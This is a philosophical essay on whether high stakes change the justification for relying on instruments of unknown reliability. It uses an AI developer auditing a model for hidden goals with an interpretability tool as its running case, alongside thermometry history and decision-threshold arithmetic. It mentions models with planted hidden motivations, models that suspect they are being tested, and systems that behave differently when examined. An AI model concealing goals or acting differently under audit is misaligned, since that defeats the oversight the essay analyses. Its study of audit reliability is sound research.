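# Whether high stakes raise the bar for relying on instruments of unknown reliability

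## The question and the ideas it needs

Scientists, doctors and engineers sometimes use an instrument before anyone has measured how often it is right. Philosophers disagree about whether this is harder to justify when more depends on the result. Companies that build AI models now face this problem in practice.

Suppose an AI developer has a new model that is nearly ready for release. The model computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. The developer's auditors want to know whether the model has a hidden goal, so they run a tool that turns activations into ordinary English. They find no sign of a hidden goal in the text, but nobody knows how often the tool would have revealed one if it were there. The developer must now decide whether to release the model.

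The imaginary developer uses a real tool, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Anthropic used it in audits of two of its Claude models before deploying them. The company warns that the tool's text can be wrong and tries to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them, so the imaginary developer relies on the tool more heavily than Anthropic says it does. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a person who decides on a release has to understand the decision and its framing, the AI system in its setting, and the justification for calling the system safe enough. The auditors' result would be part of that justification.

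### Instruments, reliability and validation

Here, an instrument is any device, test or procedure whose output people take as evidence about something they do not observe directly. Thermometers and software that inspects an AI model are both examples. The definition also has to cover how people use the instrument and interpret its output. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary for medical research, lists three components of a "test, tool, or instrument": materials, a procedure for obtaining the measurement, and criteria for interpreting it. In the developer's case, the criteria are whatever the auditors would count as a sign of a hidden goal. Two teams that use the same software but interpret its output differently are in effect using different instruments, and one could be much better than the other.

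Reliability is how often an instrument's output is right. An instrument that looks for problems needs two measures of reliability: the catch rate, which is the share of real problems it flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases it flags. Either number is nearly useless alone, because a tool that flags every case has a catch rate of 100%, and a tool that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero.

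A blind instrument cannot detect the problem in question, and it gives a clean report (an output indicating that there is no problem) whether or not the problem exists. A tool that never flags anything is one example. Its clean report looks just like one from an excellent tool.

To tell the two apart, people need validation, which means checking the instrument's outputs against cases whose true answer (the ground truth) they know by other means. Where no such cases exist, testers can sometimes make a planted case by putting in a known problem and seeing whether the instrument finds it. For example, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation, and an auditor with the text tool uncovered it 12% to 15% of the time, against less than 3% without the tool. These rates come from one contrived case, so they can't be used as the catch rate for goals a new model might have acquired without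 anyone planting them.

An instrument is always validated for some use. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines validation as establishing that performance is acceptable "for its intended purpose", and distinguishes an instrument's technical performance from its success in identifying the thing people care about. The text tool shows how much these can differ. Its makers trained it to turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation, and scored it by how closely the second activation matched the first. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a close match shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could do that and still describe the activation wrongly.

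Sometimes no ground truth is available. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used these autoencoders to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but does not say so. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so they could not compare the readings with the right answer and relied on indirect checks instead. For example, they rewrote test scenarios to look more realistic and found that the readings of suspicion fell, as expected.

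An unvalidated instrument is one that nobody has checked against known cases for the use in question, so its reliability there is unknown, though it may have a good record in other uses. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that statistical theory can justify confidence in a machine-learning model's accuracy only on new cases drawn from the same population as the old ones. For example, a model that learns to classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images works only as long as the annotations stay linked to the disease. Grote and colleagues also discuss computational reliabilism, the view that a history of correct outputs justifies trust in a model's outputs, along with safeguards such as tests under varied conditions and expert judgement. An unvalidated instrument has no such history for the use in question.

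### Unknown reliability and poor reliability

An untested instrument is different from a bad one, as a pair of smoke detectors shows.

Engineers have tested the old detector model on hundreds of real fires. It went off in half of them, with no pattern to the failures. Nobody has tested the new model on a fire. Its buyer thinks it equally likely that every detector in the batch works perfectly and that none works because the factory left the sensors unconnected. For a single detector and a single fire, the buyer should expect a one-in-two chance of an alarm from either model.

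If the room has ten alarms of the old model, the chance that all ten stay silent during a fire is about one in a thousand. With ten from the new batch, the chance is still one in two, because they all work or all fail together. But from one test fire, the buyer would learn nearly everything about the new batch and next to nothing about the old model, whose failure rate the engineers already knew.

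One can often plan around a known weakness by repeating the measurement or by giving less weight to a result when the tool finds nothing. When reliability is unknown, the same doubt may apply to every reading, and validating the tool could remove it but collecting more readings could not. The developer could run the text tool on a million more activations and get a clean reading each time, but if the tool can't detect hidden goals, those readings are worthless as evidence.

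### Four things that "relying" can mean

Suppose one executive has the final say on the release. The executive might do any of four things with the clean report, and each can be called "relying on it."

The mildest way to rely on an instrument is to raise a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates the idea with a bet. A person who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is open. An executive whom the tool makes somewhat surer that the model is sound has relied on the tool in this mild sense, and even a mediocre instrument can justify that small a change.

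Outright belief requires more, because the executive must take it as a fact that the model has no dangerous flaw and stop considering the possibility that it has one. *Partial Reliance* (Schulz 2022) calls this full reliance and contrasts it with partial reliance, in which a person gives a claim weight in proportion to their credence and keeps the alternative in mind. A high probability does not seem to be enough for outright belief. Someone with a ticket in a huge fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, on weaker odds, that their son is at school. This common example is a problem for defining belief as credence above a fixed threshold.

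Accepting a result for a purpose means deciding to stop inquiring and to proceed as though the matter were closed. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. A lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent while privately believing the opposite. A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. In a case of Bratman's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, someone about to climb a ladder believes that it is stable but does not accept this until they have checked, because so much depends on it. For the developer, acceptance might mean writing "no hidden goal" into the safety documents and ending the investigation, after which other people will rely on that statement. Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk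 of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on inconclusive evidence.

Finally, the executive can act on the report by releasing the model. People can act on a claim without believing or accepting it. Schulz discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which someone with a credence of only 0.4 that it will rain carries an umbrella, sensibly, because carrying it is little trouble. An executive could also be fairly sure that a model is sound and still hold it back.

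These cases differ partly in their stakes, meaning how much worse things go if one relies on a claim and it is false, compared with what one loses by not relying on it when it is true. For the developer, the comparison is between the harm from releasing a flawed model and the loss from holding back a sound one. This is a working definition, as the word is hard to define. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, distinguishes the stakes attached to events, to knowledge and to actions. Gao, in *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment*, reports that the philosophers Anderson and Hawthorne tried several ways of defining stakes precisely in terms of probabilities and values and found none satisfactory.

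Two accounts of reliance can agree about the stakes and a person's behaviour but disagree about whether her reliance changes. In an example from Facundo Alonso, a climber who has some doubts about a rope uses it on a small rock but refuses to use it on a big one. Alonso argues in *What is reliance?* (2014) that people typically form and revise their reliance, unlike their beliefs, in response to practical considerations. On that account, she relies on the rope at the small rock but not at the big one. On Schulz's account, her credence that the rope will hold and her partial reliance on it are the same at both rocks, and the big rock is a worse choice only because a fall from it would be much worse.

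Views about stakes and instruments differ on which kind of relying the stakes affect. Purism, in Gao's account, is the view that only factors bearing on truth, such as evidence and reliability, determine whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. A purist can still hold that what the executive does should depend on the stakes. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical factors, such as how bad it would be to be wrong, help determine the status of the belief itself. Most of its defenders apply it to knowledge or outright belief, though Gao describes some who extend it to credences. A third option is to hold that the stakes affect acceptance but not belief or credence.

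### The developer's case in numbers

Some made-up figures help compare these views more precisely. Before anyone runs the tool, there is a 10% chance that the new model has a dangerous flaw. There is an 80% chance that the tool can detect flaws of this kind. If it can, it misses 5% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. There is a 20% chance that it cannot, in which case it always gives a clean report. The auditors run the tool once and get a clean report.

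| State of the tool | Probability | Clean report if the model is flawed | Clean report if the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect such flaws | 0.8 | 5% | 95% |
| Blind | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) modelled a similar set-up in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*. Their instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers have no connection with the truth, and they gave each possibility a probability. The developer's tool differs slightly, because it makes mistakes even when it works and, when it fails, gives the same reassuring answer every time.

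Bovens and Hartmann's basic model also assumes that the instrument's reliability is independent of whether the hypothesis is true. Here, that means assuming the tool is no more likely to be blind when the model is flawed than when it is sound. This assumption is convenient but may well be false. The tool may be especially bad at describing the activations of a model with a hidden goal, in which case the figures make the tool look better than it is.

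Testers with enough known cases could measure the two 5% error rates of a working tool, but the 0.2 is somebody's credence about the tool itself. It represents the "reliability unknown" part of the example. One may doubt that anybody is entitled to such an exact figure for an untested tool.

### The question in its exact form

Those figures don't measure how much harm an error would do, so the same figures can support decisions with very different stakes. A graduate student might use the clean report to choose which model to study next, and lose a few weeks if the report is wrong. The executive uses it to release a powerful AI system, which could do enormous and irreversible harm if it is flawed.

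Suppose two people have the same clean report from an instrument that nobody has validated for the use in question, and the same evidence about the instrument. Can one of them be justified in relying on the report while the other is not, purely because the stakes of the other's decision are higher? If so, in which sense of "relying"?

Sensible policy advice can leave this open. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions limit their reliance on a claim to what the evidence for it warrants, and that they consider uncertainty together with the severity of the consequences. A regulator could follow both recommendations without knowing whether severe consequences mean that the executive has less justification for believing the report, or only that the executive needs more justification before acting. There are four main answers:

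- Stakes change only what to do: the student and the executive should have the same credence and are justified in the same beliefs, but the executive may need a higher credence before acting.
- Stakes change what one is justified in believing: on identical evidence, the student may be justified in believing that the model is sound when the executive is not.
- Stakes enter when somebody accepts a result and passes it on: an auditor who reports "no flaw" as a finding has to weigh the harm that would follow if it were wrong and others built on it.
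- Unknown reliability calls for a caution of its own: ignorance of how good the tool is gives the executive a reason to hold back that a known error rate of the same average size would not.

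## Why ordinary science may rely on instruments before they are validated

Scientists have often used instruments before anyone knew how reliable they were, and sometimes had no alternative. Validation requires a ground truth to compare against, and there may be none for the first instrument of its kind. If validation always had to come first, nobody could have begun to measure temperature.

### Thermometers without a true temperature

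Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how physicists began using thermometers before they could validate them. A liquid thermometer works because liquids expand as they warm. Its maker marks the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into equal steps. The steps are correct only if the liquid expands evenly. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives one of Chang's comparisons, in which a mercury thermometer reads 50 when an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. At most one of them can be right. Finding out which would require comparing each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, but measuring the true temperature requires a thermometer that is already trusted.

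In 1772 the natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture ought to be. Mercury came closest. Where the calculation gave 40 degrees, on a scale on which water boils at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. But the calculation needed validating too, because it assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whatever the water's temperature. John Dalton later objected that nobody had settled this, and that until someone did, the mixtures were of little use.

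In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without trying to show that any of them gave the true temperature. He tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how he built them, a property Chang calls comparability. The test assumes only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so thermometers that disagree cannot all be right. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed more as they got hotter, and at around 350°C two of them differed by 6.5 degrees. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C. Regnault concluded that above 100°C only the air thermometer deserved confidence.

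Regnault's comparability test could rule a thermometer out but could not prove one right, because it detects erratic errors but misses errors that all the instruments compared share. Several types of thermometer might each have passed while disagreeing with the other types. Regnault also never established that air expands evenly, according to NYU's notes on a later chapter. Even instruments that did not respond to temperature at all would have passed perfectly, since they would never disagree with each other.

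Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer, after discrediting mercury thermometers himself. He needed it to measure the air temperature in some thin tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate. Regnault could see that an error there would hardly change the final reading, because the tubes held so little air and mercury thermometers did not go far wrong at low temperatures. He was also testing whether the final readings agreed, however he had arrived at them.

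Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration. Scientists start from standards they cannot yet justify and use them to make better ones, which may correct the originals. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, who wanted to know the temperature at which mercury freezes. He had to assume that mercury keeps contracting regularly down to that point, which nobody had proved. Claude Pouillet later used an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and their readings converged on about −40°C.

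On Granados Mateo's reading of Chang, early standards in such cases are justified in retrospect, by the corrections they make possible. This seems right about the standards, but it leaves open whether Cavendish was justified, since he could not have had Pouillet's results among his reasons. He was surely justified in proceeding on his assumption. It is less clear whether he was justified in believing it, but he only needed to accept it for the purpose of the experiment.

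### Agreement, and how to recognise a good instrument

Regnault compared instruments of the same type. Instruments of different types can provide stronger evidence, as the philosopher Ian Hacking argued about microscopes. The philosopher of science Allan Franklin summarises the argument in *Experiment in Physics* (2002), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Biologists see the same pattern of dots, called dense bodies, in a cell whether they use an ordinary light, fluorescence or electron microscope. These microscopes depend on different physics and have different faults, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. Biologists can also interfere with the cell, for example by injecting fluid, and see whether the image changes as they expect. Neither check requires a complete theory of the microscope. People went on trusting the images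 even when the theory changed a great deal, after Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction was important to how microscopes work.

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that checks like these can settle a real dispute. He argues that a good instrument is one that gives correct results, but when the results are in dispute, scientists need a good instrument to tell which are correct. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. In his view, scientists escape it through negotiation, influenced partly by careers and social interests, and not through evidence alone.

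A dispute from the 1660s illustrates the point. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* takes the example from the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer. Christiaan Huygens built an air-pump and found that when he pumped out the air around a column of water, ordinary water fell, but water already purged of air stayed up. He came to treat this unexpected result as the mark of a good pump. Robert Boyle, who had built the original pump, took it as a sign that Huygens's pump leaked. Even after Boyle saw the effect in London in 1663, he suspected that some air had remained.

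Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber's report that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Six other experiments found none. Nobody had detected such waves before, so physicists had no known wave on which to test a detector. Franklin replies that they nevertheless had good reasons to side with Weber's critics. The critics fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and found them in the data. When they used Weber's preferred method of analysis, they could not find the pulses, and neither could Weber. The critics had also exchanged data and programs, while Weber had admitted a programming error and had reported simultaneous signals in two detectors using data recorded four hours apart.

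Franklin takes a side in the dispute he reports, but the pulses are strong evidence. They were planted signals, and they made the critics' null results informative. Collins objects that a pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave, and a detector might respond to one and not the other. He is right that detecting a stand-in doesn't prove that an instrument would detect the real thing. Failing to detect it is much more damaging, though, because an instrument that misses an easy signal can hardly be trusted to detect a subtle one. Franklin says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics.

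Boyd's answer to the regress resembles Chang's. Physicists stop the regress by adopting tentative assumptions, which later results may force them to revise. They can do this and still check their instruments a good deal. Soler, Wieber and colleagues (2013), in *Calibration*, stress that an instrument's outputs are marks with no definite physical meaning until somebody has calibrated it, and that scientists expect a new device to pass such tests before they adopt it widely. So the history supports relying on instruments before full validation, but gives much less support to relying on an instrument that nobody has checked at all.

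### Justification without inspecting the process

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is more permissive. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The believer need not know that the process is reliable. Goldman's formula does not mention stakes either, although some philosophers propose that the degree of reliability required should rise with them.

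On this theory, justification depends only on whether the tool is in fact reliable, so the executive in the developer's case could be justified in believing the clean report even though nobody knows how good the tool is. This doesn't much help an executive who cannot tell whether the tool can detect flaws. Counting true outputs can also make a useless instrument look reliable. If one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, a tool that reports every model as clean is right nine times out of ten.

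Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapt the theory to computer simulations, which perform too many steps for any person to follow. Philosophers call such processes epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, keeps Goldman's idea that one can know something by relying on a reliable process without surveying its steps. But it also requires researchers to have reasons for calling the process reliable, and they identify four sources of such reasons:

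- Verification and validation: researchers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real system.
- Robustness analysis: they build several models with different structures and see which results all of them share.
- A history of successes and failures with the techniques that went into the simulation.
- Expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the judgement of whether a result is plausible.

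Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people, and the other represented populations linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, but the second had 5% to 10% more of the population affected because its builders had assumed more uniform contact between people. The predicted timing is therefore better supported than either figure for the epidemic's size, though both models could have the timing wrong because of a shared mistake.

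Durán and Formanek think that expert knowledge on its own is a rather weak source, and that verification and validation are stronger. They say climate science has to rely more on experts because data for validation are scarce. They also require each source to be reliable itself, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

Validation is the only source of reliability in computational reliabilism that needs a ground truth. The other sources can support an instrument when no ground truth exists, but they do so by providing evidence about its reliability, which is then no longer completely unknown. Computational reliabilism therefore defends relying on an unvalidated instrument only when there is other evidence that it is reliable.

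### Whether a good record is enough

The strongest evidence for trusting opaque software is often that it has worked well so far. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that this cannot by itself justify trust in deep learning models, large networks that learn their own rules from data. The success of deep learning in general is weak evidence that a particular model is reliable, partly because nobody has a list of all the failed attempts. A particular model's score on test data is better evidence, but developers can train many models that score equally well and then behave very differently in use. Rare events may also be so numerous and varied that no test set contains all the ones that matter.

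Duede argues that a telescope or a mercury thermometer works through a physical process that connects it to the thing observed. Once people have found the conditions under which the instrument works, they can count on the process to continue, because mercury, for example, always expands when it warms. This would explain why seventeenth-century astronomers could trust telescopes on little more than their record, without knowing why lenses magnified. A simulation lacks this physical connection, but its builders know the principles behind its procedure and can work out where they apply. With a deep learning model, scientists have neither the physical connection nor the known principles. They can see every number in the network and still not know what rule it has learned or where the rule will stop working.

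Duede thinks trust in these models can be justified, and that techniques for examining how models behave may eventually provide a new kind of justification. He also allows that opacity doesn't matter where scientists can verify the outputs independently.

Durán rejects the idea that justification has to come from inside the model. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and looks for signs of reliability in technical performance, scientific practice, and how research communities debate and accept results. The disagreement with Duede is limited, since neither trusts a track record alone. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 95%, but Durán argues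 that no level of accuracy in sorting the photographs would justify believing that a person is a criminal, because facial traits alone are no basis for that conclusion.

A more radical response is to stop trying to justify claims of reliability in new settings. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that any such justification is circular where the ground truth is inaccessible or unstable, because it assumes that the new setting resembles the old ones. They recommend aiming for optimality, which means doing about as well as the best method available. Their preferred strategy, from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, combines the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those that have succeeded more often. If there are *m* methods and *n* rounds of prediction, the strategy's success rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls short of the best method's by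 at most

$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten methods, the shortfall is at most 0.027 after 10,000 rounds and 0.27 after 100. After one round the formula gives 2.7, which guarantees nothing, since a success rate cannot fall short by more than 1. The strategy also requires feedback after each round on which methods were right. It suits a scientist who makes many predictions and survives the bad ones, but gives no assurance to someone who must make a single irreversible decision. Even in the long run, the strategy may perform poorly, because the best available method may be poor.

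### An error that cost little

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported a result that contradicted established physics. They had timed neutrinos, which are very light particles, over the roughly 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector in Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team checked its equipment and found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system, and as Boyd recounts, it eventually revised its interpretation. Physicists using ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, also timed neutrinos and found that they did not travel faster than light.

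The mistake took up some physicists' time and probably embarrassed several of them, but nobody had built anything that depended on neutrinos travelling faster than light. Weber's claim had a similar history. By 1975, according to Nautilus, physicists agreed that he had not substantiated it, and the search for gravitational waves went on.

### What makes early reliance acceptable

Relying on an instrument before validating it seems acceptable in these cases because of some mixture of four conditions: errors do little harm; people find and correct them later; independent checks exist, as they did for the microscopes and for OPERA; and the thing measured does not react to being measured in a way that hides the answer.

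That last condition needs some care, since almost everything reacts a little to being examined. A cold thermometer cools the tea, and Hacking's biologists wanted the cell to react when they injected it. The problem arises when something behaves differently because it is being examined, like a restaurant kitchen that is clean only on days when the inspector comes. More inspections of the same kind would then produce more misleading results. Mercury and neutrinos don't do this, but whether AI models do is a separate question.

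Two of these conditions already assume, at least partly, that the stakes are low. Saying that errors do little harm is almost the same as saying that the stakes are low. Saying that people will correct errors later assumes that the harm can wait for the correction or that they can reverse it. Neither condition makes a reading more likely to be true. The prospect of correction gave Cavendish a reason to go ahead without being sure, but Pouillet's later work did not raise the probability that Cavendish's assumption was correct.

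Independent checks and the absence of a misleading reaction bear on whether the instrument is right. The microscopes' agreement would be just as good evidence if a surgeon's next decision depended on it. The case from ordinary science therefore combines two arguments: that scientists often have more evidence about an unvalidated instrument than the word "unvalidated" suggests, and that they can tolerate being wrong.

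Even in an important field, relying on an instrument for a particular task can carry low stakes. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán describes researchers who used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify an arthritis drug called baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. If researchers test such a suggestion in a trial before doctors prescribe the drug widely, an error can lead to nothing worse than a failed trial. If doctors prescribed the drug based only on the system's output, the same error could harm many patients, even though the evidence for the suggestion would be the same.

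Suppose that Regnault's air thermometer controlled a boiler that would explode if the reading were three degrees out. His evidence would be the same as before. Air thermometers agree to within 0.3 degrees, but nobody has shown that air expands evenly. Most people would want to know more before they lit the boiler. They might think that Regnault's belief in the thermometer was no longer justified, or that it was just as justified as before but not enough to act on. We cannot learn which view is right from the history of thermometry, because Regnault never had to make that decision.

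## The view that stakes change only what to do

A purist would say that Regnault's belief in his air thermometer would be just as justified if the thermometer controlled a dangerous boiler, and that he would only need to be surer before lighting the boiler.

Purists can make this precise with expected-utility theory, in which a rational person chooses the option with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability. The stakes determine how high a person's credence must be before they act, while the credence itself depends on the evidence. *Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers* concludes that knowledge and action cannot have the same standard, since only action has to take account of practical concerns. Stakes can still be a good reason to keep looking for evidence. *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* accepts that practical factors matter to how people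 inquire and form beliefs, and denies only that they matter to the epistemic evaluation of those beliefs.

### How sure is sure enough

In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer worked out a formula for how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues set out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). It also applies to the developer's decision if a flaw replaces the disease and holding the model back replaces treatment.

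Let *p* be the probability that the model is flawed. Releasing a flawed model costs *L* more than holding it back would have, and holding back a sound model costs *D* more than releasing it would have. The average loss is then *pL* from releasing and (1 − *p*)*D* from holding back. The executive should release the model only if the first is smaller:

$$pL < (1-p)D, \quad\text{which means}\quad p < \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

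Only the ratio of *L* to *D* matters. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the executive should release the model whenever it is more likely sound than flawed. If releasing a flawed model is 99 times as bad as the other mistake, the executive should release the model only if the probability of a flaw is below 1%. As *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* points out, a decision-maker who knows this threshold does not need the separate values of the outcomes to make the choice.

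*Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as a link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision. The stakes affect the threshold but not *p*, and Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the model assumes this independence. They warn that doctors can accidentally violate this assumption if they define a disease by the events that treatment should prevent, such as new blood clots, because they may then count the same clots in both the probability and the harm.

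A purist could make a similar complaint about an executive who lets the stakes affect both the estimated chance of a flaw and the threshold for holding a model back. Suppose the evidence supports a 3% chance of a flaw and the threshold is 4.8%. An executive who raises the estimate to 5% because an error would be so serious will hold the model back. But the threshold is already as low as 4.8% for that same reason, so the executive has counted the stakes twice.

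### What one clean report permits

In the developer's example, a flawed model can get a clean report in two ways. The tool may work but miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or it may be blind, which has a probability of 0.2. So the chance of a clean report is 0.24 if the model is flawed. If the model is sound, it is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96. The chance of a flaw was 10% before the auditors ran the tool, and after a clean report it is

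$$\frac{0.1\times 0.24}{0.1\times 0.24+0.9\times 0.96}=\frac{0.024}{0.888}\approx 2.7\%.$$

On the purist view, that is the right credence for both the graduate student and the executive, and the report is equally good evidence whatever the costs. The costs affect only whether the executive should release the model. If *L* is 20 times *D*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the executive should release it. If *L* is 1,000 times *D*, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the executive should hold it back.

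The clean report raises the break-even ratio of *L* to *D* from 9 to 36, so it changes the decision only when *L* is between 9 and 36 times *D*. Below that range the executive would have released the model without a report, and above it one clean report is not enough to justify release.

The lack of validation only partly explains the verdict at 1,000. Even if the auditors confirmed that the tool can detect flaws of this kind, it would still miss 5% of them, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report would be about 0.6%, nearly six times the threshold. The executive would need a better tool, or more evidence of another kind.

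At the lower stakes, the executive needs only very rough figures. When *L* is 20 times *D*, the decision is the same for any probability of blindness below about 40%. This partly answers the worry that nobody can justify an exact figure like 0.2 for an untested tool. But it doesn't help an executive who has no idea whether the probability is nearer 10% or 90%.

Five sixths of the risk remaining after the clean report comes from the possibility that the tool cannot detect the problem, so another clean report from the same tool would reduce the risk only slightly.

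The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. A patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much should want the disease to be twice as probable before accepting treatment. Patients mostly bear both kinds of harm themselves, but the executive doesn't, and if *L* includes only the company's losses, the threshold will be far too lenient.

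### The costs of waiting and of doing without the tool

Since only the ratio matters, high stakes do not always raise the bar. If *L* and *D* both become a thousand times larger, the threshold stays the same. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two medical examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat a patient who probably doesn't have it. Chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting it. Both diseases are deadly, but the thresholds differ because needless chemotherapy does more harm than needless malaria treatment.

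Suppose that releasing a flawed model would do 1,000 units of harm and holding back a sound one would do 1 unit. Releasing the model is then the better choice only if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.1%. Now suppose the new model would replace one with a serious security hole, so that holding it back would leave customers exposed and do 50 units of harm. The threshold rises to 4.8%, and a 2.7% chance of a flaw is low enough for release. A company that wants to release its product has a motive to exaggerate the harm of waiting, so its estimate of that harm deserves as much suspicion as the tool.

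A developer might also refuse to use an unvalidated tool, but it would then have to rely on something else. The initial 10% may have come from experience with earlier models or from a hunch, and its reliability may be unknown too. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the threshold approach to malaria in rural Burkina Faso, where doctors face the same difficulty because they must still decide whom to treat if they ignore the rapid test.

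The table gives the average loss from three policies in the developer's example, in multiples of *D*.

| Policy | *L* is 20 times *D* | *L* is 1,000 times *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 2.0 | 100 |
| Hold back without testing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Release only after a clean report | 0.5 | 24 |

With the lower stakes, following the tool is the best of the three options. With the higher stakes, it is much better than releasing the model on a hunch but much worse than holding the model back. Whether the company should stop using the tool therefore depends on what it would do instead, so a critic has to show more than that the tool is unreliable.

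The executive can also find out more before deciding, an option the formula omits. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold is for a doctor who has no further test available, but a developer can usually try to validate its tool. Suppose the tool has given a clean report, *L* is 20 times *D*, and a decisive check would show whether the tool can detect such flaws. The executive would release the model with more confidence if it can, and hold the model back otherwise. The check would cut the average loss from about 0.54*D* to 0.29*D*, so it is worth running if the loss from running it is less than a quarter of *D*, even though the threshold already permits release. When *L* is 1,000 times *D*, the same check would be useless for this decision, because the executive should hold the model back whatever the result.

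A purist can therefore insist on validation before a serious decision without claiming that the stakes weaken anyone's justification. Validation is worthwhile when its result could change the decision and a mistake would do a lot of harm.

### Why people stop saying "I know"

The word "know" appears in none of these calculations, but people use it when they discuss whether to act, and they seem more reluctant to use it as the stakes rise. Baron Reed (2014), in *Practical Matters Do Not Affect Whether You Know*, discusses two diners who hear a waiter say that a cake contains no nuts. Jamie has no allergy, and most philosophers would agree that she knows the cake is free of nuts. Sasha could die from eating nuts and ought to have the waiter check with the chef. Many people would hesitate to say that Sasha knows, although she heard the same thing as Jamie. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment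 conclude that Sasha doesn't know because the stakes are high for her, so purists need a different explanation for people's hesitation.

Reed thinks that knowledge comes in degrees because justification does. Jamie and Sasha both know, but Sasha needs a higher degree of knowledge, perhaps close to certainty, before it is rational for her to eat the cake. The word "knows" can refer to any of these degrees, and speakers usually mean whichever is useful at the time. Someone who says that Sasha doesn't know means that she doesn't know well enough to eat the cake.

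Reed imagines an experiment on stress to show that a person can still know something when the stakes are high. In the experiment, Reed is asked when Julius Caesar was born. A right answer earns a jelly bean, a wrong one brings a horrible electric shock, and silence has no consequences. Reed remembers that the year was 100 BC but is not sure enough to risk the shock, and so stays silent while thinking, "I know it's 100 BC." That thought seems perfectly natural.

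In a second version, Reed plays two games at once. The second game pays $1,000 for a right answer and punishes a wrong one with a slap on the wrist, so it is rational to answer in that game and stay silent in the first. Some defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold that people may treat a claim as a reason for acting if and only if they know it. On that principle, Reed would both know and not know Caesar's birth year at the same time. One could avoid the contradiction by saying that Reed knows it for one game and not for the other, but people don't ordinarily talk about knowledge that way. The executive could be in a similar position if the same clean report bore on both a small internal trial and a worldwide release.

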